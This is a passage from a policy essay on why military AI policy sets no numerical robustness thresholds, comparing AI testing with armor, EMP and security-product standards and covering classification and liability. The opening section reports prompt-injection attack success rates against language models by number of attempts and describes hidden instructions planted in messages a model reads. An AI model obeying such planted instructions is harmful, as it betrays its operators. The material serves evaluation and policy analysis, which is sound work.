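| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 17.7% | 70.0% (200 attempts) | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% (200 attempts) | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5, benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | VentureBeat |
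| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | Schneier on Security |

The number of attempts greatly affects an attacker's chance of success, and testers have to measure that effect because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt figure. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 on the benchmark of strong attacks had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure is 63%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

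A military program could apply these figures to its own enemy by considering how many attempts that enemy would get. An enemy who can slip a hidden instruction into one captured radio message gets one attempt, while one who can post freely on a public channel that the model reads might get hundreds.

Safeguards outside the model also affect how often attacks succeed. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, they cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% against an attacker allowed 100 attempts at each test environment. A threshold would have to specify whether it applies to the model or to the complete system, as it would for the drone.

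The published numbers also have most of the weaknesses described above. When Opus 4.5 used a computer with extended thinking on, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. The other 200-attempt figures for computer use, such as 28.6% and 85.7%, would fit a test with only 14 scenarios (4 out of 14 and 12 out of 14). If so, a result of zero is consistent with a true success rate as high as 19%. Opus 4.6 did much worse on a graphical interface, which might mean the newer model was weaker, the attack was stronger, or both.

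Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The benchmark of strong attacks on which Opus 4.5 did so poorly in 2025 was too easy by mid-2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the company dropped it because its recent models were all scoring at or near the maximum. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan built it with government AI institutes in the UK and US as well as other developers. But its attacks had worked well across several models and were not designed specifically for Opus 5. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

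Even a perfect score does not prove that a system can resist every attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Under the rule for random trials, this would put the failure rate below about 2.3%, but only for similar scenarios and similarly skilled attackers. The article contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

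Publishing a measurement is also easier than promising to meet a threshold, because a company that reports a 2.0% attack success rate in July hasn't guaranteed any particular rate in August. An official choosing a model to summarize drone reports would still learn far more from "2.0% after 15 attempts on this benchmark" than from "the developer assessed adversarial threats". The figures are imperfect but good enough to compare models and identify a very bad one.

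### Which thresholds can be tested

Current measurement methods can't support a threshold that covers all attacks. Requirements such as "The detector must be robust to adversarial attack" and "no more than 1% of attacks may succeed" can't be tested because nobody can list all the attacks. Passing a fixed public set of attacks doesn't prove robustness either. A randomized smoothing certificate also can't be relied on as protection against paint and nets, at least at the sizes a truck crew would use.

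Several narrower kinds of threshold are possible:

- **A named attack.** The detector must find 80% of trucks under a specified net at a specified height. Different teams can repeat this test and should get similar results, but the enemy may use another net.
- **A named attacker.** A red team with a copy of the detector, six weeks and a fixed budget must not be able to push the detection rate below 60%. This allows for attacks that nobody thought of when writing the requirement. The result depends on the team's skill, so the program would have to specify that too.
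- **A certified limit.** The classifier must have certificates for a given share of test images against small digital changes, such as slight tampering with a video feed, or against a patch of limited size.

All of these thresholds work better for rejecting a system than for approving one. The detector has failed if a credible attack pushes it below 60%, but if no attack does, the testers may have missed one that would. A program should therefore be ready to withdraw a pass when someone finds a better attack.

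The immaturity explanation therefore accounts quite well for the lack of a general robustness score in department policy, but it is a much weaker excuse for a program that knows which nets the enemy uses and still sets no detection rate for them.

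## Defense requirements that do put numbers on hostile action

For decades, armed forces have set numerical requirements for resisting enemy attacks, often with imperfect measurements. Armor has to stop a particular bullet at a particular speed, and a command center has to keep out most of the current from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Buyers of security products can choose the level of attacker capability a product must withstand. For hacking attacks on weapons, which are the most similar to attacks on AI, the Pentagon relies much more on categories and descriptions than on numbers.

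### Armor and a named bullet

The Department of Defense's *V50 Ballistic Test for Armor* (1997), or MIL-STD-662F, explains how to test body armor, aircraft seats, vehicle windows and other armor against small arms. V50 is the velocity at which a projectile has a 50% chance of getting through. The contract names the projectile, and the tester then follows these steps:

1. Mount the armor and place a thin aluminum sheet about six inches behind it.
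2. Fire the first shot 75 to 100 feet per second (ft/s) faster than the required V50.
3. Hold the sheet up to a light. If any light comes through, the shot penetrated.
4. After a penetration, fire the next shot more slowly. After a stop, fire it faster. The steps are 50 or 100 ft/s until there is one of each result, then 50 ft/s.
5. Average the fastest stopped shots and an equal number of the slowest penetrating shots, usually two to five of each. They must all fall within a spread set for the contract, often 60 to 125 ft/s.

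Suppose the required V50 is 2,000 ft/s. The first and fourth shots, both at 2,090 ft/s, get through, and the armor stops the second and third, at 1,990 and 2,040. The four speeds average about 2,053 ft/s, so the armor passes. If a sample falls short, the buyer rejects the whole production lot it came from, unless the specification allows a retest.

The standard also settles many disputes in advance. For example, a shot doesn't count if the bullet tilts more than five degrees from its line of flight or hits too close to earlier damage.

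V50 is the speed at which armor stops half the bullets fired at it. Buyers would rather know the highest speed at which nothing gets through, but finding rare penetrations takes many shots. The Department of Defense explains that firing tests are expensive and that testers can't control a bullet's speed precisely, so they have to estimate from a few shots. Buyers can compensate by requiring a V50 well above the speed the armor is likely to face. An imperfect measure can therefore support a threshold, which counts against the explanation that AI guidance sets none because AI metrics are too immature.

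*A Review of the V50 Ballistic Test Requirements of MIL-A-46100* shows that the minimum V50s are in a specification for armor plate. The test standard doesn't set any. The specification has tables for at least five projectiles, from a .30-caliber armor-piercing bullet to a 20 mm round, and the required velocity depends on the plate's thickness.

Both the armor standard and the Pentagon's AI manuals leave the numbers to other documents, so that isn't unusual in itself. But the armor standard gives testers a method for producing a figure that should mean much the same in any laboratory, and the AI test manual has no such method for robustness.

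The armor standard also helps buyers relate a test result to a battlefield by listing the speeds of American, Soviet and Chinese rounds at various distances. One Soviet 7.62 mm bullet leaves the gun at 2,836 ft/s and slows to 2,067 ft/s at 300 meters. If the armor in the example was tested with that bullet, it would stop about half of those bullets at a little over 300 meters. No comparable table converts a detector's score on altered image files into a detection rate for painted trucks.

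### Electromagnetic pulse and a specified current

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can drive large currents through cables and destroy electronics. The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (1998) sets minimum protection for fixed command and communications sites that must operate without even a brief interruption. A metal shield encloses the equipment, and each electrical line that enters has a protective device.

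Testers can't set off a nuclear weapon, so they inject a current into a line outside the shield and measure what gets inside. For commercial power lines, the main test pulse is 5,000 amperes across all the wires together. It rises within 20 billionths of a second and lasts about half a microsecond. No more than 10 amperes may get through. For data lines the limit is 0.1 amperes, or one fifty-thousandth of the pulse. Testers also inject slower pulses into lines from outside the site, including one that lasts 20 seconds or more, and these must not damage the protective devices or degrade their performance. (These are the 1998 figures. The catalog standards.ie lists a July 2021 revision as the current edition.)

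A separate Secret document describes the underlying threat, but a contractor can check a protective device against the published currents without seeing that document.

The 10-ampere limit is partly a convention. A device that lets 12 amperes through fails, even if the equipment behind it would have survived. The standard therefore adds a second test, normally run by the government, after the equipment is installed and working. If the simulated pulse disrupts something, the official responsible for operations at the site decides whether the disruption would have aborted the mission. Like the official who receives a report on the vehicle detector, this one has to use judgment, but only after the protection has met numerical limits.

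Sites must also repeat tests at set intervals, because damage to a shield can go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, a retrained detector could lose its ability to detect trucks under camouflage nets while still working perfectly on trucks in the open.

### Security products and a rated attacker

Hackers can choose from many kinds of attack and invent new ones, so a single standard attack would be a poor test of a security product. The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating such products, instead rates how much an attack demands of the attacker. The rating, called attack potential, adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, gives these ranges for the general method:

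| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) |

A layman who breaks a product in a few days, with public information and unlimited access, scores 1. A team of experts that needs over six months, critical secrets and difficult access scores 48. Equipment adds points to either score. The total puts the attack in one of five categories, which Sweden's defense procurement agency, FMV, lists as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

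Common Criteria's *CEM:2022*, the evaluators' manual, turns these categories into pass rules. At one of the lower levels of evaluation, evaluators search for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and fail the product if an attacker with Basic potential could succeed. They report attacks that need a stronger attacker but don't fail the product for them. At the next level, the product must also withstand an attacker with Enhanced-Basic potential. Evaluators must record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them and get an equivalent result.

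This comparison is the most useful of the three for AI because evaluators can reach a verdict without listing every attack. A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, as it is with attacks on a detector. The ratings also depend on judgment. Two evaluators could disagree about whether an attack needs a competent engineer or an expert, and their disagreement could decide whether the product passes.

The scores could also be misleading for an attack that is hard to invent but easy to copy. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, partly because someone might publish a script that makes the attack easy to repeat. It then adds the two scores. Under a similar scheme, a paint pattern that took experts five months to design would earn many points even if any truck crew could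 copy it in an afternoon. An army should worry more about the copying time, because the enemy has to design the pattern only once.

A buyer also can't tell from a certificate alone how strong an attacker the product withstood, because levels differ and ISO/IEC (2022) describes a specification-based approach to evaluation alongside the attack-based one.

### Cyber survivability

Around 2015, the Pentagon had a cybersecurity problem that resembles its current problem with AI. Its operational testers kept finding the same serious vulnerabilities in almost every system. CSIAC, a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity, notes that every tested system was officially authorized to operate and that more than 40 department instructions gave guidance on cyber. But the systems had no threshold performance requirements for cybersecurity or for continuing to work after an attack.

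*Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems* (Pitcher and Andress, 2021) reports that the deputy secretary of defense told the Joint Staff to develop a key performance parameter for cybersecurity. The result was the cyber survivability endorsement, a review of cyber requirements within the existing parameter for system survivability.

The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) sets out the procedure. The service that wants the drone would rate the type of mission, the capability of the likely adversary (on a five-level threat scale), how much the drone depends on computers and networks, and how bad it would be to lose the drone. These ratings put the drone in a risk category, which helps determine which "cyber survivability attributes" it needs. The service then adapts sample wording for each attribute to the drone.

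The attributes describe what a system should be able to do to prevent, mitigate, recover from and adapt to cyberattacks. For two of them, the guide recommends keeping a record of approved hardware and software by version number, and considering whether to ask the developer for a machine-readable list of components. Both are good practice, but a drone with perfect records could still be easy to hack.

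The Joint Staff calls the resulting statements "threshold performance requirements", but the term is looser here than it is for armor. The guide is "purposely not prescriptive" about how to determine a system's overall cyber risk posture. It lists nine existing assessments, guides and tools, but says they are not enough to define a measurable posture for the department. In 2022 the Joint Staff was still working on a repeatable and testable measure.

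In *Cyber Resiliency Framework and Cyber Survivability Attributes*, Laderman, Bodeau and colleagues match the attributes to design principles, techniques and security controls rather than test scores. An inspector can check whether a control is present, but not how long it would hold off an expert team.

A program can still set a number for that. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023) presents the framework as a way to describe thresholds for specific systems, including those that use AI. By July 2022 the Joint Staff had reviewed more than 340 requirements documents under it, covering over 200 systems. Some of these documents may contain good measurements, but requirements tailored to real systems are probably restricted or classified. The endorsement was mandatory only under the joint requirements process, which the department has since ordered to end, so the endorsement's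 future probably depends on the individual services.

The endorsement is some evidence that the Pentagon isn't treating AI as a special case. It began with an order to write a cyber requirement with the same status as speed or range, and seven years later there was still no uniform way to measure the result. The likely reason is that it's hard to measure how well any system, whether a radio or a neural network, resists an opponent who can choose new attacks.

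### Which AI systems meet the same conditions

Four conditions seem to make the armor, pulse and security product thresholds workable.

The buyer and the maker need to agree on a reference threat, such as a named bullet, a specified current or a rated attacker. The Joint Staff's threat levels only partly meet this need, because they describe an adversary but do not specify exactly what a tester should do to the drone.

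The test has to be repeatable, so that a failed supplier can't simply blame the laboratory.

The result should also stay valid after the enemy learns of it. An enemy who reads a V50 report can't make the same bullet penetrate better at the same speed. The enemy can use a more powerful bullet, but engineers can roughly predict the effect. Common Criteria results are easier to invalidate, because once someone publishes a script, a layman may be able to carry out an attack that used to require an expert.

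Finally, an institution has to update the threat when the enemy improves.

The table shows how some AI systems do on the first three conditions.

| System and attack | Agreed threat | Repeatable test | Valid once the enemy knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector, specified net | Yes, if the program names the net | Yes, with enough trucks | For that net only |
| Vehicle detector, paint designed to fool it | Possible, by fixing the attacker's time and access | Partly, because the result depends on the team | Poor |
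| Image classifier certified against small digital changes | Yes, a size limit | Yes | Yes, within the limit |
| Language model, hidden instructions | Partly, through shared benchmarks | Yes for a fixed set of attacks | Poor |

The certified classifier does best, because its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model. But the certificates cover only changes much smaller than those a coat of paint would make. The third condition is usually the hardest to meet for the attacks that armies have most reason to worry about.

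Disguises also have no common scale comparable to a bullet's velocity. Armor that stops a bullet at 2,500 ft/s will usually stop the same bullet at 2,000 ft/s, but a detector that works against a thick net may still fail against a small painted pattern.

A usable scale may exist within one kind of disguise. Testers could borrow the armor procedure and start with a net over 50% of a truck. If the detector finds the truck, they cover 60% of the next one, and if it misses, they cover 40%. After enough trucks, they could estimate how much netting hides a truck half the time. Two laboratories could compare their estimates, and a program could set a minimum, but the figure would apply only to netting and not to other disguises such as paint.

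The fourth condition depends more on organization than on technology. Someone would have to collect new disguises from the battlefield, decide which belong in the standard test, and remove outdated ones. The Pentagon's AI office already issues guidance on testing, so it could plausibly do this with help from intelligence staff. Government AI institutes have done some of this work for language models.

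### Designing to the test

The main danger of a fixed reference threat is that developers will design systems that beat only that threat. If the drone's requirement specifies one net, the developer can buy that net, photograph thousands of trucks under it, and train the detector on the photos. The score might rise from 60% to 95% with no improvement against any other net. The program would pay for this work and might also gain false confidence in the detector.

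Armor has this problem too, which is a good reason to test it against several projectiles. The problem is probably worse for AI, because steel that stops a heavy bullet will usually stop many lighter ones, while a detector can learn the texture of one net and little else.

One reply is to revise the threat regularly. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a version of its guide to rating attacks on secure hardware, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), in August 2023 and replaced it 18 months later with ENISA (2025). A presentation at the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012) described keeping the ratings at or close to the state of the art. Under the Common Criteria manual, when a new product contains a component that has already passed evaluation, evaluators must also look for weaknesses made public since it passed and reconsider older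 ones if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

Tests for AI need revising at least this often. The 1997 armor standard is still a sensible way to test a vest, but Anthropic's 2025 benchmark for prompt injection was too easy by mid-2026. Frequent revisions also make earlier passes go out of date. If the standard net changes in September, a detector that passed in March has to be tested again, and the contract should specify who pays.

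Another reply is to keep part of the test secret. The armor standard does this in a small way, because the shots normally hit the sample in a random pattern and the maker can't reinforce only the spots that will be hit. Common Criteria evaluators can add unplanned attacks. The Pentagon's AI test manual already requires test data that developers never see, so a program could do the same with nets, and might show the developer three and keep seven back. If the detector finds 92% of trucks under the three and 58% under the seven, the developer has mostly trained it to recognize particular nets.

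The hidden nets become less secret with each test, however, because a developer who fails learns something about them from the report before trying again. A supplier could also fairly object to a contract that allows any disguise at all, so the program would have to disclose the general type of net and the range of sizes and colors.

Hidden nets do not replace an adaptive attack, so a program that can afford it should give a red team time to search for the net that works best.

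Even with these weaknesses, a reference threat is probably better than none. If the requirement doesn't mention camouflage nets, a developer who wants a high score has a strong incentive to train the detector on trucks in the open.

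## Whether the numbers are classified

Some robustness thresholds may exist in classified documents. Publishing how well a detector performs against each disguise would help an enemy choose the most effective one, so an army has good reason to keep test results secret, and sometimes thresholds too. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for omitting the requirement to set a threshold, because a public policy can require programs to meet a classified number.

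### What an enemy could learn

A test of the vehicle detector involves a threat model, a threshold, a test method and a result. Publishing some of these would do much more harm than publishing others.

The threat model lists the disguises the army expects. If it covers three kinds of net and no paint, an enemy who read it would conclude that paint is worth trying. The list could also expose an intelligence source, for instance if only one enemy unit had ever used one of the nets.

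A threshold by itself reveals much less. A threshold of 80% means the army would accept a detector that misses one truck in five, but the detector it buys may miss far fewer. Several thresholds together reveal more. If the program requires 80% under nets and only 50% under paint, the enemy can guess that the program expects paint to work better.

The test method is usually the safest part to publish. An enemy gains little from learning that testers hide 100 trucks, fly over them and count what the system marks. The Pentagon has long published its test methods for armor and electromagnetic pulse. The main exceptions are details such as which camouflage nets the testers withhold from the developer.

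Test results are the most sensitive numbers. An enemy who learned that the detector finds 92% of netted trucks but only 20% of painted ones would know to buy paint rather than nets.

A military can publish a standard and withhold the result. The US Air Force said in 2024 that its KC-46 tanker had a mission capable rate of 62%, apparently 18 percentage points below the standard, which would be 80%. Defense Daily's *No Word on Whether KC-46 MC Rates Have Improved Since 2024* reports that the Air Force has declined to state the rate since 2025, so outsiders still know the standard but not the current rate.

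### What officials may classify

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out when American officials may classify information. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

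A 20% detection rate against painted trucks would almost certainly qualify for classification. An 80% threshold might, but the official would have to explain what harm publishing it would cause. The order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or when there is significant doubt about the need. Classification should also be temporary. If the official can't settle on an earlier end date, the default is 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information, and officials can extend a shorter period up to 25 years.

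One rule supports broader secrecy by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts don't. Suppose 20 programs each publish a detection rate under the same net. A single figure would do little harm, but a table of all 20 would show the enemy which sensors the net defeats.

The order gives the Pentagon little basis for classifying figures that a company produces independently about its own product. If the army buys a commercial language model to summarize drone reports, the developer's published attack success rates would normally stay public, even if the army classifies its own tests.

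### Restricted test reports

The Pentagon also restricts some information that isn't secret enough to classify, under the label "controlled unclassified information". In January 2022, its operational test office for the first time issued two versions of its annual report, a public one and a restricted one for department staff and Congress. The office's acting head had said that some unclassified information "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense (2022). The military services would decide what to restrict for each weapon, which gave them a chance to hide their own bad results.

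The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained and released the restricted version. Inside Defense reported POGO's finding that the F-35 fighter fleet averaged just 61% availability. Breaking Defense read the F-35 section closely and found little that would surprise people who follow the program. So a restricted label doesn't mean the material is very revealing.

A coalition of advocacy groups objected at the time, in a letter published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition to Pentagon*. They distinguished information that an adversary could exploit from "inconvenient information" that casts doubt on a weapon's effectiveness. The distinction is useful for an aircraft's availability but harder to apply to AI under attack, because a 20% detection rate against painted trucks, for example, is both inconvenient for the program and very useful to the enemy.

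The office dropped the two-version system a year later, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. In 2022, Congress extended the U.S. Code's requirement for an unrestricted version to controlled unclassified reports. But in July 2026, the office took its old reports off its public website. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon used the same reasoning as the classification rule on collections of facts, referring to "disparate, unclassified data points".

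The office seems to have removed the links to the reports but left the files online. On August 17, POGO found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the reports, and it set up its own archive. A Pentagon official would not clarify whether future reports will be public, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*.

The U.S. Code doesn't specify how much detail the unrestricted version must contain about any one weapon, so a public report that never mentions attacks on a detector is not evidence that the detector withstood them. The office could still disclose that a system "did not meet its classified robustness requirement", which would confirm that a requirement exists without helping an enemy choose a disguise.

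### The unpublished British guidance

Paragraph 168 of the British Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936 requires a model developed with classified data to have at least the same classification as the data. Projects must also consider whether combining the data calls for a higher classification. A detector trained on secret drone footage would therefore be classified as secret or higher.

This rule explains why outsiders can't inspect some models, but not why they can't see a threshold. A project can set a threshold such as "80% under this net" before it collects any footage. The rule also doesn't cover test results, so officials would have to use other rules to restrict the results for a detector trained on public photographs.

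Some of the British guidance is unpublished. The ministry first issued JSP 936 internally and planned to publish Part 1, the directive, "when appropriate", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Part 2, the accompanying guidance, was due during 2024. In November 2025, *JSP 936*, a web page for the ministry's AI ethics cards, described Part 2 as "not currently available to the general public". No public version seems to have appeared since.

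Part 2 could contain robustness figures, but it is not an especially likely place for a secret passing score. It is meant to offer guidance and good practice, so a number there would be compulsory only if another document made it so. The resource page describes it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and tells readers who want access to ask their contact at the ministry or its research laboratory. The preliminary guidance included a model card template, sets of assurance questions and case studies.

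Unpublished guidance isn't necessarily classified. The UK Ministry of Defence's public list of its rulebooks, *Joint Service Publication (JSP)*, says that some are not on the government's website.

The published directive also replaces references to other internal documents with "[extant internal policy]". One replacement is in paragraph 196, which requires projects to include AI-specific risks such as data poisoning in their security assessments. The ministry says the replacements don't materially affect the content. This is plausible if the removed references are to general security rules, but outsiders can't check whether one of those documents sets a threshold.

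### Public rules with secret numbers

If secrecy were the only obstacle, the Pentagon could put the numbers in a classified annex. The 2009 order on classification directs officials to use a classified addendum, whenever practicable, when only a small part of a document is secret. The AI test manual could require a system to "achieve the detection rates in Annex C", and an enemy who read the manual without the annex would learn only that the rates exist.

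The US government used a similar approach for commercial AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

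This threshold concerns a model's ability to attack computers, not its resistance to attack. Crossing it is not a failure, and the developer can choose whether to give the government early access. The order is therefore not a precedent for rejecting a weak vehicle detector, but it does show that officials can publicly require a numerical threshold while keeping its value unpublished.

Officials can also publish the number but keep the reason for it secret, as the Pentagon does with its electromagnetic pulse standard. Similarly, a drone program could publish a detection rate for an ordinary net that is about as hard to see through as a classified one, but someone would have to check that the two nets are equally hard for the detector to see through.

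The AI test manual takes its performance metrics from each program's requirements process, not from a department-wide annex. This is fairly good evidence against a secret department-wide threshold, because programs would need to know about the threshold to comply with it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the department could share the threshold with programs in a restricted memo. Individual programs could also have classified thresholds in their own requirements.

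### What an outside reader can infer

The lack of a published robustness threshold shouldn't change an outsider's estimate of whether the Pentagon has a secret, department-wide one, because a secret threshold would be unpublished too. An outsider who initially thought the chance was 50% should still think so.

The lack of a public reference to a secret number is more informative. If a department with such a threshold would mention it in public policy 60% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 29%:

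0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

Now suppose the question is whether one particular drone program has a secret threshold. Its requirements and test plan would probably stay inside the government anyway, so the chance of a public reference might be only 5%. Finding none would lower the estimate from 50% to about 49%. (All these starting figures are guesses, but silence is less informative whenever a public reference was unlikely in the first place.)

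Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident about what the public policies require, and moderately doubtful that a secret threshold covers the whole department. But they can't conclude that a particular drone has no threshold, or that any threshold it has is a good one.

The absence of published thresholds is weaker evidence that none exist when the government withholds more of its work on AI testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, as of August 4, 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for reviewing AI models under the June order. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

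Auditors with access to program files could count the AI programs that have a robustness threshold and publish the total without disclosing the programs, the attacks or the threshold values.

### What secrecy costs suppliers and allies

A company can't deliberately build a detector to meet a number it has never seen. A large contractor with cleared staff may be able to read the annex, while a small company may have to guess. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) raises a similar problem with the June order: developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified threshold.

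Officials could reduce this drawback by keeping only the most sensitive details secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details of the government's benchmark should be classified, but argues for publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the decision process. A drone program could similarly announce that the detector will face nets and paint, and that the company must demonstrate its detection rate with 95% confidence, but show the exact nets and rates only to cleared bidders.

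Secrecy also limits who can look for weaknesses. If a detector is classified because of its training footage, a red team needs clearance and secure computers to attack it, while an enemy with a stolen copy needs neither. Most university researchers could not help, even though researchers outside the original design teams found many of the flaws in published AI defenses.

In Britain, secrecy could also make it harder to reuse a model. When a new project reuses one, JSP 936 requires the project's risk owner to have appropriate access to information about the model, which should include its known weaknesses. If a second project wants to reuse the drone's detector but isn't told that it misses painted trucks, its risk owner can't properly judge the risk. The project would have to get access to that information, repeat the tests or find another detector.

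Allies have a similar problem. If the Americans disclose only that a detector "passed", the British officer approving its use doesn't know whether it found 60% or 95% of the trucks, or what was hiding them. The two governments can exchange classified figures, and the American order requires US officials to give foreign information at least equivalent protection. But a third country in the same operation might not receive the figures, and its commander would have to decide without them how far to trust the drone.

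## Whether fear of liability explains the missing numbers

Officials may also have left robustness thresholds out of policy because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a written number against them. No official or drafter seems to have given this reason in public, so it remains a guess. The best test is whether a number would make a lawsuit harder to defend. It would do so for the American government only in rare cases. The fear is more reasonable for the British government, and more reasonable still for the companies that build the systems.

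The British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI offers little support for this explanation. It requires projects to take legal advice at the outset and to comply with national and international law, but it doesn't discuss limiting the ministry's exposure to lawsuits. It also requires projects to report known vulnerabilities to the risk owner, and those reports would be very useful to a plaintiff. A memo reporting that the detector misses four painted trucks out of five could do at least as much harm in court as a robustness threshold of 80%.

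Officials have discussed liability openly in another context. The Department of Defense's *Contractor Personnel Authorized To Accompany U.S. Armed Forces* (2008), a rule about contractors who deploy with troops, responded to concerns that it might take away some of contractors' defenses in lawsuits. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the department warned that contractors should not expect to avoid accountability for their own actions by invoking the government's sovereignty.

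### How a specific rule removes the government's protection

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for harm caused by a federal employee's negligence, with several exceptions. The most relevant one covers "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgment based on public policy, even if the official used that judgment badly.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception. A two-month-old boy took an oral polio vaccine, caught polio and became almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged that one agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data, and that another had knowingly released a batch that failed safety standards. The Court unanimously refused to dismiss either claim. It held that when a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific course of action, the official has no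 discretion for the exception to protect.

Suppose Pentagon policy prohibited fielding any vehicle detector that finds fewer than 80% of trucks under a certain net. An official who knowingly fielded one that found 55% would be in much the same position as an official who knowingly released the bad vaccine. Without the threshold, fielding that detector would be a judgment about military risk, which the exception would probably protect. This difference is the best legal argument for leaving the number out.

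However, the claim about missing test data concerned a process requirement. The Pentagon's AI test manual already requires live fire testing to include evasion, so a program that skipped it could also lose the government's protection. If drafters had wanted to avoid this risk altogether, they would have written "may" or "consider" throughout.

A numerical threshold also makes a wrong assessment harder to defend. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the exception would cover an agency that checked the vaccine and mistakenly concluded that it complied. The answer depends on whether checking compliance involves policy judgment or only objective science. Counting 55 trucks out of 100 takes almost no judgment, unlike deciding that a detector is "suitably robust." Even so, the vaccine regulators set numerical standards, including one that required the original virus strain to cause no harmful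 effect when given to at least 100,000 susceptible people.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a dispute over how federal regulators had supervised a failing savings institution, made the exception more favorable to officials. The exception protects the government when an employee obeys a mandatory regulation, but not when the employee violates it. If the rule leaves the employee a choice, courts strongly presume that the choice rests on policy and is therefore protected.

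Drafters could use that presumption to set a threshold at little legal risk. For example, a policy could require 80% unless the milestone decision authority signs a waiver explaining why troops need the drone anyway. An official who signed a waiver would be exercising discretion that the policy allows. If an official ignored the threshold without a waiver, the government would lose the exception and the case could continue, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that negligence caused the harm.

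Choosing the number also carries fairly little legal risk. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the selection of a design for military equipment as a discretionary function, because it can involve trading safety against combat effectiveness. A plaintiff's argument that the Pentagon should have chosen 90% instead of 80% would therefore probably fail.

### Who could sue the American government

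Most people harmed when an attack makes an AI system fail couldn't recover damages from the US government, whatever its policy said about thresholds. Suppose an enemy paints its trucks so that a drone's detector misses them, and the trucks' crews ambush a convoy. The Feres doctrine, named after a 1950 Supreme Court decision, bars the convoy's soldiers from suing the government under the Tort Claims Act for injuries in the course of military service.

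Civilians near the fighting face other obstacles. The combatant activities exception bars claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime, and another exception bars claims arising in a foreign country. In 1988, the crew of a US Navy cruiser with the computerized Aegis air defense system mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and several companies that helped build the system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relying on the combatant activities exception.

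A robustness threshold matters mainly when an enemy is attacking the system, which is also when legal protections against liability are strongest. A drone that crashes into a house during a domestic exercise could lead to a lawsuit, but its score against enemy camouflage would probably be irrelevant. Domestic sabotage is a possible exception. If someone poisoned the data behind an engine repair tool and an aircraft crashed in the United States, a missed threshold for data poisoning could matter a great deal in a lawsuit by people on the ground.

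### What a number does for a contractor

Soldiers who can't sue the government can sometimes sue the manufacturer. In the 1988 helicopter case, David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling for the manufacturer and sent the case back, but it adopted what lawyers call the government contractor defense. State law can't impose liability for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

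1. The United States approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
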